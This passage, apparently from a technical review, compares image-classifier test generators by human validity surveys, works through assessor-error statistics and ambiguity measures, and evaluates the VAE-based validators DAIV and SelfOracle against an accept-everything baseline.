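| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
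| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Across both starting steps, the 15 generators reported 1,819 failures. Both assessors judged 1,177 of the images (65%) valid. They confirmed 634 of the failures (35%), in which the image was valid and also kept the expected label.

### From reported failures to true ones

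On SVHN, the classifier agreed with the requested label for 95 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds. The search then found a misclassification for all 95, a success rate of 100% if only failures are counted. But both assessors recognised a house number in only 22 of these images, and only 4 of those showed the expected digit.

Of the diffusion model's 87 reported failures on MNIST, 35 were valid images and 12 were true failures. On pizza, all 73 images were valid and 63 were true failures. In all three cases the search reported a failure for every usable seed, so the rate of reported failures does not reflect the share of true ones, which ranged from 4% to 86%.

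Counting reported failures can also rank the generators in the wrong order. On SVHN, the diffusion model had the most reported failures (95) and the VAE the fewest (66), but the GAN had the most true failures (15), followed by the VAE (8) and the diffusion model (4).

Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model did badly on MNIST because it was originally trained on colour images and because small, simple images lack enough complexity for the diffusion process to exploit. For ImageNet, they adapted the model to each of the two classes separately. This may also have helped, since a model tuned only on pizza is less likely to generate something else.

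The classifiers probably matter as well, because a better classifier leaves fewer true failures to find, as argued in the previous section. In an earlier study with human assessors, Riccio and Tonella found that failures reported for a high-quality classifier are more likely to be invalid than those reported for a poor one. The classifiers of Maryam and colleagues ranged in accuracy from 99.46% on MNIST to 75% on ImageNet, and ImageNet yielded the largest share of true failures. But SVHN yielded a smaller share than MNIST, even though the SVHN classifier was less accurate, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

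The SVHN counts also qualify the finding that larger steps do no clear harm. The three SVHN generators together reported 135 failures with the smaller step and 244 with the larger one, but 27 were true in each case. The diffusion model's true failures fell from 15 in 66 reports to 4 in 95, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. On MNIST, the larger step raised the number of true failures from 13 to 90. Overall, 69% of images were valid with the smaller step and 62% with the larger one, but these averages don't show either effect.

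The article's counts are more reliable than the ratios in its text. For example, according to the text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. The counts are 37 and 5, so the difference is 32 and the ratio is about seven.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella had already asked 220 Mechanical Turk workers much the same question, with the same approval threshold and attention check. Their study includes generators that edit pixels or curves. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a generative model's first layers instead of the model's input coordinates.

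Each generator supplied 100 images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which made none for ImageNet. That gives 1,080 images in 110 surveys, with two assessors for each. Every survey mixed images from all the generators, so a careless assessor could not lower the score of just one generator.

The first figure in each cell of the next table is the share of images that people judged valid, after Riccio and Tonella removed images on which the two assessors disagreed. The second is the share of valid images that kept the expected label.

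| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

Sinvad on SVHN has the second-highest validity in its column but ties for the lowest label preservation. The two assessors usually recognised a house number, but rarely the expected 5. They agreed that 67 of the 100 images were valid, but only about six of those (9%) preserved the label. A tester who removed every invalid image by hand would therefore still have about 61 false reports.

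DLFuzz's result on SVHN is harder to explain. It adds only slight noise, which should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, yet half of its valid images lost their label. People may have been unable to read some of the original seeds properly, since SVHN pictures are small and often blurred. Asking assessors about the unaltered seeds as well, as Tramèr and colleagues did with MNIST digits, would settle this.

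Riccio and Tonella name a different cause of invalid images for each kind of generator:

- For generators that edit pixels, the cause is corruption of too many pixels. DeepXplore's brightness effect turned some seeds almost completely white or black. Such tools either set no limit or limit only each single change, so small changes can add up to a large one. Riccio and Tonella recommend a limit on the total distance from the seed.
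- For generative models, they blame a lack of continuity in the latent space, meaning that a small move in the coordinates can lead to an image that makes no sense. They add that Sinvad does not keep the model's internal values within the range seen in training, whereas Feature Perturbations does.
- For DeepJanus, the cause is a poor description of the domain, as with the redrawn house numbers.

They did not test these explanations by changing one mechanism at a time. The explanation for Sinvad has the best support, because Sinvad and Feature Perturbations generated their ImageNet images with the same pretrained GAN. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations were valid, while the assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 and judged 4 of those invalid.

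They also propose combining the approaches. A generative model would make new images, an automated check would remove those that are probably invalid, and a pixel editor would make faint changes to the rest. The published label preservation rates suggest that people would have to relabel the new images before the pixel editing, because some house numbers would already have the wrong label.

### Why the two validity rates are not comparable

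Riccio and Tonella report that 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images were valid, while Maryam and colleagues report 39% for their own VAE generator on SVHN at the larger step. Much of this gap arises because the two teams count disagreements differently.

Riccio and Tonella calculate the validity rate by dividing the number of images that both assessors call valid by the number on which the assessors agree. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disagreements, but the percentages in their table count them in the denominator, which lowers the rate.

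Both rates can be calculated for the earlier study because Riccio and Tonella give the counts behind their comparison of automated validators with people. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images.

| SVHN generator | Both say valid | Both say invalid | Disagree | v / (v + i) | v / (v + i + d) | True failures (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 52 | 16 | 32 | 77% | 52% | 41 |
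| DLFuzz | 70 | 3 | 27 | 96% | 70% | 35 |
| Sinvad | 67 | 7 | 26 | 90% | 67% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81% | 61% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 46 | 30 | 24 | 61% | 46% | 4 |

Using the later study's denominator lowers Sinvad's rate from 90% to 67% on SVHN and from 60% to 30% on ImageNet. The rates barely change on MNIST because the assessors rarely disagreed there.

The reverse conversion is impossible because the table by Maryam and colleagues does not separate images that both assessors rejected from those on which they disagreed. The 73 of the diffusion model's 95 SVHN images that were not counted as valid may therefore include some disputed ones. If the assessors disagreed on a quarter of the 95, the same share as in the earlier study, excluding those images would raise the validity rate from 23% to about 31%.

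Even with a common denominator, the studies differ in their starting digits, classifiers and searches. Riccio and Tonella started only from 5s, while Maryam and colleagues started from all ten digits.

Dropping disputed images and keeping them in the denominator can both distort the share of valid images. Dropping them is accurate only if they are valid as often as the rest, which is unlikely because people disagree most about images that are hard to read. Keeping them counts them all as invalid, so one careless click can make a clear digit count as invalid. It is safer to report the share both ways, with every disputed image counted as invalid and with every one counted as valid. For Sinvad on SVHN, these shares are 67% and 93%, so the published 90% is near the top of the range. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of the labels in existing image benchmarks, gives bounds of this kind by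 counting every "unclear" answer first as correct and then as wrong.

### What additional assessors add

Several assessors can correct each other's mistakes, but how well this works depends on the rule for combining their answers and on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each image is either valid or invalid, and each assessor misjudges 10% of images, independently of the others.

If two assessors are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They disagree on the remaining 18%. If the researchers keep only the images the assessors agree on, 1 ÷ 82, or 1.2%, of those have the wrong verdict.

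With three assessors and a majority vote, the verdict is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

A majority of five assessors is wrong only if at least three of them err, which the same calculation gives a probability of 0.9%. Requiring two assessors to agree produces fewer errors than a majority vote of three, but it discards nearly a fifth of the images.

Now suppose that the assessors share half of their errors. On 5% of images, something misleads all of them, such as a neighbouring digit at the edge of a house number. On the rest, they err independently, often enough to bring each assessor's overall error rate to 10%.

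| Rule | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Wrong verdicts, half the errors shared | Images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessors, keep agreed images | 1.2% | 5.8% | 18%, or 9.5% with shared errors |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | None |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | None |

Adding assessors cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because voting cannot remove an error that everyone makes. With two assessors, shared errors also halve the rate of disagreement, so the survey would look more reliable even though its share of wrong verdicts had grown almost fivefold.

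In the earlier study, assessors disagreed on about 4% of the MNIST images and 27% of the SVHN images, averaged over the five generators. Riccio and Tonella recruited the assessors in the same way for both datasets, so carelessness should have been about equally common. Most of the additional disagreement on SVHN must therefore come from the images themselves.

Careless assessors can also inflate validity. An assessor who clicks at random among eleven buttons, ten of them for digits, calls an image valid ten times out of eleven. Two such assessors would both call an image valid 83% of the time and both call it invalid less than 1% of the time, so the validity rate would be 99% after disagreements were removed. Label preservation is harder to inflate, because they would both choose the expected digit for only about one in a hundred of the images they both called valid. DLFuzz's 99% label preservation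 on MNIST therefore shows that assessors were looking at the images, which its 100% validity alone would not have shown.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the latent space of a conditional GAN for digits that a classifier would misclassify. Five Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each image as one of the ten digits or "N/A", and the researchers took the majority vote. For real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

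In one study, attacks on two MNIST classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes produced 1,000 misclassified images per digit for each classifier. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. By comparison, only 42 of the 96 MNIST failures (44%) from the GAN of Maryam and colleagues were true failures.

Some of that difference probably comes from the search. Song and colleagues added a term that rewards images a second classifier still assigns to the intended class, and another that keeps the coordinates close to their starting point. The voting rule matters too. If assessors err independently on 10% of images, a majority of five confirms 99% of clear digits, whereas requiring two assessors to both be right confirms only 81%. However, collecting five votes per image takes 100,000 judgements for two sets of 10,000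 images.

Researchers can also measure assessors' errors on images with known answers and correct the result. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses the formula

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

where p_obs is the share of labels that the annotator calls wrong, f_w is the share of correct labels that the annotator mistakenly calls wrong, and f_c is the share of wrong labels that the annotator lets pass. The audit's annotator had an f_w of 0% and an f_c of 29% on the control images. If such a person called 20% of labels wrong, the corrected share would be 0.20 ÷ 0.71, or 28%. The correction works only if the controls are about as hard as the images under study. Real MNIST digits, for instance, are poor controls for generated ones that look halfway between a 4 and a 9.

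### Images with more than one right answer

The worked example assumes that each image has one correct verdict. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) study images that have no single correct verdict. They call an image x truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the probability that x belongs to class c, is above zero for more than one class.

A program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images illustrates the difference between ambiguous and invalid images. If an ultrasound is too unclear for anyone to decide whether it shows cancer, it is ambiguous, and the program should report a probability. If the image isn't an ultrasound, it is invalid, and the program should give no answer.

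An "above zero" threshold could count almost any 7 as ambiguous, since someone might read it as a 1. Weiss and colleagues used a stricter rule in practice. For each pair of classes, their generator, AmbiGuess, trains a network on images of those two classes alone and draws new images from the region between them in the latent space. The network estimates the probability of each class, and the researchers kept only test images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

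Weiss and colleagues also looked for ambiguous digits in MNIST itself. From the 10,000 test images, they took the 300 that a classifier was least certain about and picked out the 18 that looked most ambiguous to them. Only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and some were ordinary digits that only the classifier was unsure about. So a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether people would find an image ambiguous.

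AmbiGuess generated large numbers of images meant to be ambiguous between two labels. Classifiers trained partly on similar images ranked the more probable label first 53% of the time and in their top two 98% of the time. This shows that the images were ambiguous to the classifiers in the intended way, but not that they are ambiguous to people. The evidence for people is the researchers' own review of 300 images per image set. They thought few of the digits were bad, but concede that one of them, meant to lie between 1 and 4, might look invalid to some people. They leave a proper experiment with human assessors to future work.

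Two assessors cannot reliably identify an ambiguous image. If half of all people would read a digit as a 4 and half as a 9, two assessors will agree half of the time, and the image will be recorded as a clear 4 or a clear 9. If five assessors choose only between those two digits, one digit always gets a majority, so the majority label never shows that the image is ambiguous.

Vote counts preserve evidence that an image is ambiguous, which is lost when researchers publish only the winning label. If people are equally likely to read an image as either of two digits, five of them will split three to two 62.5% of the time. On a clear digit that each person misreads 10% of the time, such a split occurs in about 8% of cases, even if everyone who misreads it picks the same wrong digit.

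In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) used Sinvad, a tool they developed, to search for images just across the classifier's border between two classes. They made matching images from the same seeds with two standard methods that alter pixels. About 300 people per image set rated images from MNIST and from EMNIST, a similar set of handwritten letters. Each generated image received about 30 ratings, enough to see ambiguity directly. People scored from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the rival class, instead of choosing one class.

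From these ratings Kang and colleagues calculated two numbers:

confusion = 5 − |rival score − seed score|

acceptability = rival score + seed score

A clear 7 might score 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", giving a confusion of 1 and an acceptability of 6. An image halfway between a 7 and a 9 might score 3 for each, giving a confusion of 5 and the same acceptability of 6. Random static would score 1 for each, giving a confusion of 5 but an acceptability of only 2. Both measures are needed because confusion alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from a meaningless one.

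Sinvad's images were more confusing than the original and both pixel-based versions in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST comparisons. Their average acceptability on MNIST was 6.12, against 6.24 for real test digits, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also took longer over them, averaging 7.2 seconds against 6.1 for real digits.

Kang and colleagues count it as a success that Sinvad's images can confuse people as well as the classifier. A search among raw pixels can fool a classifier without changing what people see, so they take people's confusion as a sign that Sinvad searches among realistic images. This is a fair argument about realism, but ambiguous images are a problem for a tester who attaches one expected label to each image. If people half read an image as another digit, it is weak evidence that the classifier answered wrongly. This ambiguity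 probably explains why Riccio and Tonella found that only 58% of Sinvad's valid MNIST images kept their label.

Other surveys let assessors express doubt. Weissl and colleagues let them answer "Unsure" when they cannot decide whether the original class is still there, and report the share of such answers separately from label preservation, realism and agreement between assessors. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, names the class and offers three answers: the assessor clearly recognises the class, the class seems to fit once one knows the label, or the image clearly shows something else. The middle answer is useful because it identifies images that people accept only with a hint.

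Naming the class can also bias assessors, since people may see a pizza more readily after reading the word "pizza". Merabishvili and colleagues asked their two assessors whether each image was "a valid example of this class", so their acceptance rates may be somewhat high. They removed all information about the settings and the classifier's output so that the assessors could not favour one setting over another, which makes the comparison between settings more trustworthy than the rates.

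### How far the results apply

Riccio and Tonella used only one class per image set (pizza for ImageNet) to limit computation, so their results may not carry over to other classes. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the share of images that kept the intended label varied widely by digit. For the two classifiers, it was 86% and 90% for 5s, 97% and 96% for 8s, and 48% and 57% for 1s.

Maryam and colleagues avoided this problem on the small image sets by using all the classes, but they tested only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, pizza and teddy bear. At the larger step, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizza images kept their label, compared with 56% of its valid teddy bear images.

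The ImageNet samples in the earlier study are also very small. Sinvad's 83% label preservation is five images out of six, so one more failure would have lowered it to 67%. Where all 20 images from a generator were valid, the true invalidity rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The later study has larger ImageNet samples for its GAN and diffusion model, but its VAE produced only 14 usable teddy bear seeds and 25 usable pizza seeds.

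Crowd workers can judge pictures of digits, pizzas and teddy bears well, but not specialist pictures such as those of power-grid insulators. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that suit crowd workers. Song and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST because they considered the classes more ambiguous for workers. Kang and colleagues left Fashion-MNIST out of their survey because it is hard to imagine a picture that could be either a sneaker or a T-shirt. Much of the evidence about what people see in generated images therefore concerns handwritten characters.

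## Autoencoders that test whether an image resembles the training data

Surveys of people, such as the one by Riccio and Tonella, are too slow for everyday testing, so software engineers also use validators. Two of these, DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) and SelfOracle, use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test and reject new images that the VAE reproduces badly. They check whether an image is in-distribution, and the human surveys can be used to test whether this also indicates that the image is valid.

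### How a VAE learns

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a list of coordinates z, usually much shorter than the list of pixels, and the decoder turns z back into an image. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this design and made both steps probabilistic. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the coordinate at random from the corresponding normal distribution. The decoder then outputs a probability distribution for the pixels instead of a single image.

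Training should produce a model that gives high probability to the training images. In the model, an image arises in two steps. The coordinates come from a fixed distribution p(z), normally with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the image then comes from the decoder's distribution p(x | z). The overall probability p(x) averages over every possible z, and no program can calculate that average exactly when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds log p(x):

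L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs, and E is the average over coordinates drawn from it. The term E[log p(x | z)] is high when the decoder can recover the image from its coordinates, so it measures reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. For normal distributions it has a simple formula:

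KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the coordinates

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to this penalty, but it carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8. Storing detail increases the penalty, so training favours coordinates that help to rebuild many of the training images, such as the slant of a digit.

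The difference log p(x) − L(x) is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of z for that image. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x).

### Why poor reconstruction counts as a warning

*Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) proposes using a VAE to detect unusual data. If engineers train the VAE only on normal examples, it should rebuild those well and fail on anything else, because its coordinates describe only how normal examples vary. The paper's VAE for MNIST passes the 784 pixels of a digit through a layer of 400 units into 200 coordinates, which describe pen strokes and are little use for rebuilding a shirt.

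*Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that VAE-based anomaly detection approximates p(x), the probability of the image. It also proposes a score computed from the encoder alone as a simpler and more efficient alternative to reconstruction error.

A tester who uses such a score as a validity check assumes that the VAE rebuilds unfamiliar images badly and that unfamiliar images are invalid. The validator wrongly accepts a meaningless image if the VAE can rebuild it, and wrongly rejects a readable image if it is unfamiliar.

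### DAIV: a threshold between two image sets

DAIV uses An and Cho's score, the *reconstruction probability*. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the program draws one or more sets of coordinates from them. For each set, the decoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for every pixel. The program then calculates how probable the original image is under those values and averages the results. For one set of coordinates, the logarithm of the probability is

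log p(x | z) = −Σ [(x − m)² / 2s² + log s + ½ log 2π], summed over the pixels

Because the formula divides by s², an error counts for more where the decoder expects little variation. Suppose a background pixel is black (0) in nearly every training image, and the decoder predicts 0 with s = 0.02. At the edge of a stroke, where digits vary, it might predict a value with s = 0.3. If a generator brightens both pixels by 0.1 from the predicted value, the first part of the formula is 12.5 for the background pixel and about 0.06 for the edge pixel, a ratio of more than 200. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why faint grey behind a digit can make its score much worse.

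To turn the score into a verdict, Dola and colleagues need a cut-off, which they find with a second image set:

1. They train the VAE on the training images of the classifier under test.
2. They choose a set of images with the same dimensions but unrelated categories to serve as examples of invalid input. As the opening section described, this is Fashion-MNIST for MNIST and CIFAR-10 for SVHN.
3. They calculate the reconstruction probability of the test images from both sets and try a range of thresholds.
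4. They keep the threshold with the highest F-measure and reject any generated image that scores below it.

The F-measure combines precision P, the share of rejected images that really come from the foreign set, with recall R, the share of foreign images that the validator rejects:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

On SVHN, the chosen threshold rejected 2.4% of the 26,032 real house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs were used, about 9,381 of the roughly 10,006 rejected images came from CIFAR-10, so precision, recall and F were all about 0.94. On MNIST, DAIV rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures, for an F of 0.99.

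These figures show that DAIV can tell digits from clothing. However, a test generator seldom turns a digit into an image of clothing, and the procedure includes no damaged digits. Where the threshold falls among smudged, speckled or half-erased digits therefore depends on how the clothing images happened to score.

An and Cho argue that a probability is a more objective cut-off than a reconstruction error because 1% means the same thing for any data. For continuous pixel values, however, the score is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and is not itself a probability. This is presumably why Dola and colleagues had to search for a threshold instead of picking a percentage.

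### SelfOracle: a threshold from a false-alarm rate

SelfOracle needs no examples of invalid input. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it to monitor the camera images of a self-driving car and raise an alarm when conditions become unfamiliar. It uses the mean squared difference between an image x and its reconstruction x′:

e = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

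W, H and C are the width, height and number of colour channels. Every pixel counts equally here, whereas DAIV gives more weight to pixels that rarely vary.

Stocco and colleagues calculate e for all the training images and fit a Gamma distribution to the results. This is a family of skewed curves for positive numbers, with one parameter α for the shape and another for the scale. They choose it because a sum of squared, normally distributed errors with different variances approximately follows such a curve. The tester then names an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the error that a training image would exceed with probability ε:

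θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F, the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve, gives the share of errors below any value. In the driving-image example, the fitted shape is α = 15. With ε = 1%, θ is about 1.7 times the average error. Lowering ε to 0.01% raises θ to about 2.25 times the average, so the validator accepts more images.

SelfOracle did well at its original task, predicting 77% of the crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues tested it in 72 simulations with three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including rain, fog, snow and a cycle of day and night. With one of the driving networks and a VAE, the false-alarm rate in familiar conditions was 4.2% for a target of 5% and 0.3% for a target of 1%, so the fitted curve did not understate the errors on new images.

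A driving monitor and a validity check have different purposes. Heavy rain at night is a good reason to warn the driver, but an image of it is still a valid picture of a road, and a tester may want to know how the network handles it. A validator that rejects the image because the training set contained only sunny scenes prevents that test.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that its only connection with the driving network is the shared training set. This matters much less for judging validity than for predicting when a particular network will fail, because whether people can recognise a 5 does not depend on the classifier being tested.

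### How many generated images DAIV rejects

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to measure how much of existing generators' output lies outside the training distribution. As before, "invalid" means that the model of the training data rejected the image, not that people did.

They tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate more neurons. They used four MNIST classifiers, with accuracies of 98.66% to 99.08%, and four SVHN classifiers, with accuracies of 94.69% to 96%. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 random test images for each dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and ran for up to 12 hours.

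On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the generated images, but the average hides large differences:

- It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, for all eight classifiers.
- For MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the images in which DeepXplore had pasted a patch of random pixels, but fewer than 1% of those with DeepXplore's "blackout" squares.
- DeepXplore's lighting change led to rejection rates of 94% and 63% for two of the MNIST classifiers and under 1% for the other two.
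- For DLFuzz, the rate was between 36% and 46% for three MNIST classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. For SVHN it was between 9% and 20%.

The same generator could therefore appear nearly faultless or nearly useless depending on the classifier that it attacked.

Dola and colleagues also examined *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level for at least one test image. Testers use it to measure how thorough their tests are. In one example, the first 100 accepted images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons of LeNet-1, a coverage of 0.692. The first 100 rejected images activated 35. Together the two groups activated 42, a coverage of 0.808, so including the rejected images added six neurons to the count. Some of that increase might come from doubling the number of images, and the example has no second hundred accepted images for comparison.

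Across the eight networks, three generators and four versions of coverage, rejected images matched or exceeded the coverage of accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no accepted images, so its rejected images could not have lower coverage. Without DeepConcolic, the share is a little under 60%. Dola and colleagues also found that rejected images raised total coverage by more than 10% in a quarter of cases. The value of this increase to a tester depends on whether coverage from such images matters, which a later section discusses.

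### The same images under a second model

If the 42% figure reflected a property of the generators, another good model of the training data should give a similar figure. Dola and colleagues repeated the analysis with PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so calculates an image's probability density directly. They set its threshold the same way and got almost the same separation, with F-measures of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.92 on SVHN.

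PixelCNN++ also rejected everything from DeepConcolic, and it rejected fewer of DeepXplore's images than the VAE did. The results for DLFuzz changed most. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images, including those for the classifier where the VAE had rejected under 1%. On SVHN it rejected more than 60%, while the VAE rejected 9% to 20%. Dola and colleagues conclude that the number of invalid tests depends on the model used to judge them.

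That is a serious problem for using the number as a measure of validity. Both models separate digits from clothing almost perfectly, yet one accepts a whole batch of faintly altered digits and the other rejects it. In Riccio and Tonella's survey, people assessed MNIST images from a different DLFuzz run, and all 99 images on which the two assessors agreed were judged valid.

### Searching for failures that the VAE accepts

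A validator can also guide the search. DeepXplore already changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases its objective g(x), which rewards disagreement between networks and newly activated neurons. Dola and colleagues add the reconstruction probability to this objective:

objective(x) = g(x) + λ · p(x | m, s)

The weight λ sets how strongly the search is kept close to the training data, and was chosen by trying a range of values. The search takes up to 30 steps from each seed. It returns an image only if the networks disagree about it and its reconstruction probability is above the threshold.

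From 200 seeds per image set, the combined search found 5.6 times as many accepted failures as plain DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. For LeNet-1, the number rose from 1 to 29. The average time to find an accepted failure fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, because plain DeepXplore used much of its search time on images that the VAE then rejected. Coverage of the accepted images was at least as high as with plain DeepXplore.

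The combined search generates "only valid inputs" by construction, since the VAE that guides it is also used to judge validity. No person checked whether the additional images were readable digits. Some may not be, because a search for high VAE scores will favor images that the VAE scores too highly. The search could then exploit the mistakes of both the VAE and the classifier, rather than only the classifier's as before.

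Dola and colleagues suggest putting the same kind of check in front of a deployed network, so that the combined system would return an error for unfamiliar images. Testers would then have to test the network on familiar images and the check itself on a much wider range of images.

### Both validators against people

Riccio and Tonella ran DAIV and SelfOracle on the images from their survey, so the validators can be compared with people image by image. They trained both VAEs on the classifier's training set and gave them very similar designs. Dola and colleagues had not used ImageNet, so for that dataset Riccio and Tonella chose CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, as DAIV's examples of invalid input. They set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate at 0.01%, reasoning that most of the original test images are normal by construction.

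That setting makes SelfOracle very lenient. In the driving experiments, Stocco and colleagues had found that rates below 1% brought both false and correct alarms close to zero, which made the tool useless.

After excluding the images on which the two assessors disagreed, 914 remain. The table gives the counts for each image set, combined over all the generators.

| Image set | Images | Invalid according to people | Of these, rejected by DAIV | Of these, rejected by SelfOracle | Valid images rejected by DAIV | Valid images rejected by SelfOracle |
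|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 478 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 138 | 60 |
| SVHN | 366 | 70 | 40 | 29 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 70 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected, and the only images the validators rejected were readable digits. On ImageNet, they accepted every image.

Riccio and Tonella summarise the comparison as a good match, with an accuracy of 78%. Accuracy is the share of images on which the validator and the assessors give the same verdict. Whether 78% is good depends on what a useless validator would score. One such validator is the *accept-everything baseline*, which calls every image valid. Its accuracy is the share of images that the assessors call valid: 459 of 478 on MNIST, 296 of 366 on SVHN and 64 of 70 on ImageNet.

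| Image set | Averaging method | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pooled over images | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| MNIST | Mean over generators | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | Pooled over images | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| SVHN | Mean over generators | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | Pooled over images | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| ImageNet | Mean over generators | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

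The published averages are means over generators, so each generator has equal weight however many of its images the assessors agreed on. This weighting matters only on ImageNet, where half of Sinvad's 20 images were dropped because the assessors disagreed. The 78% is the mean of the six published averages, one for each validator on each image set, so the 70 ImageNet images count as much as the 478 from MNIST. Pooled over all 914 images, DAIV's accuracy is 70% and SelfOracle's is 81%, while accepting every image would give 90%.

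Neither validator beat the baseline on any of the three image sets. SelfOracle's better accuracy comes mostly from rejecting fewer images, which brings it closer to a program that rejects nothing.

The study's statistical test doesn't change this conclusion. It compares how many images the validator and the assessors accepted, and finding no significant difference counts towards a match. On ImageNet, the validators matched the assessors perfectly for DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, but the assessors had accepted all 20 images from each, so a program that accepts every image would have matched them just as well.

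SVHN is the only set on which the validators detected invalid images, and most of their success there comes from one generator. DeepJanus had redrawn the house numbers in black and white, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images. People judged 30 of the 76 invalid and 46 valid. Rejecting every DeepJanus image and accepting all others would be 76.5% accurate, slightly above SelfOracle's 76.0%. SelfOracle detected the unfamiliar style but could not separate readable house numbers from unreadable ones within it.

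DAIV's strangest result was on DeepXplore's MNIST images, of which people judged 75 valid and 18 invalid. DAIV accepted all 18 invalid images but only 10 of the valid ones, so it agreed with people on 11% of the 93 images.

Filtering does not always leave testers with a cleaner batch of images. On MNIST, DAIV discards 138 readable digits and raises the share of invalid images from 4.0% to 5.6%. On SVHN, DAIV lowers the share from 19% to 12% but discards 78 valid images, while SelfOracle lowers it to 14% and discards 47.

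The baseline is hard to beat in this study partly because most of the images were valid. On SVHN, DAIV accepted 74% of the valid images and rejected 57% of the invalid ones. At those rates, DAIV would beat the baseline on batches with more than about 32% invalid images, and SelfOracle would at its own rates above about 28%. Some of Maryam and colleagues' SVHN batches probably contain that many. But the rates were measured largely on DeepJanus images, so they may not hold for other generators. On MNIST and ImageNet, neither validator rejected any invalid images, so a larger share of them would not help either validator beat the baseline.

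### A readable digit on grey, and a patchwork

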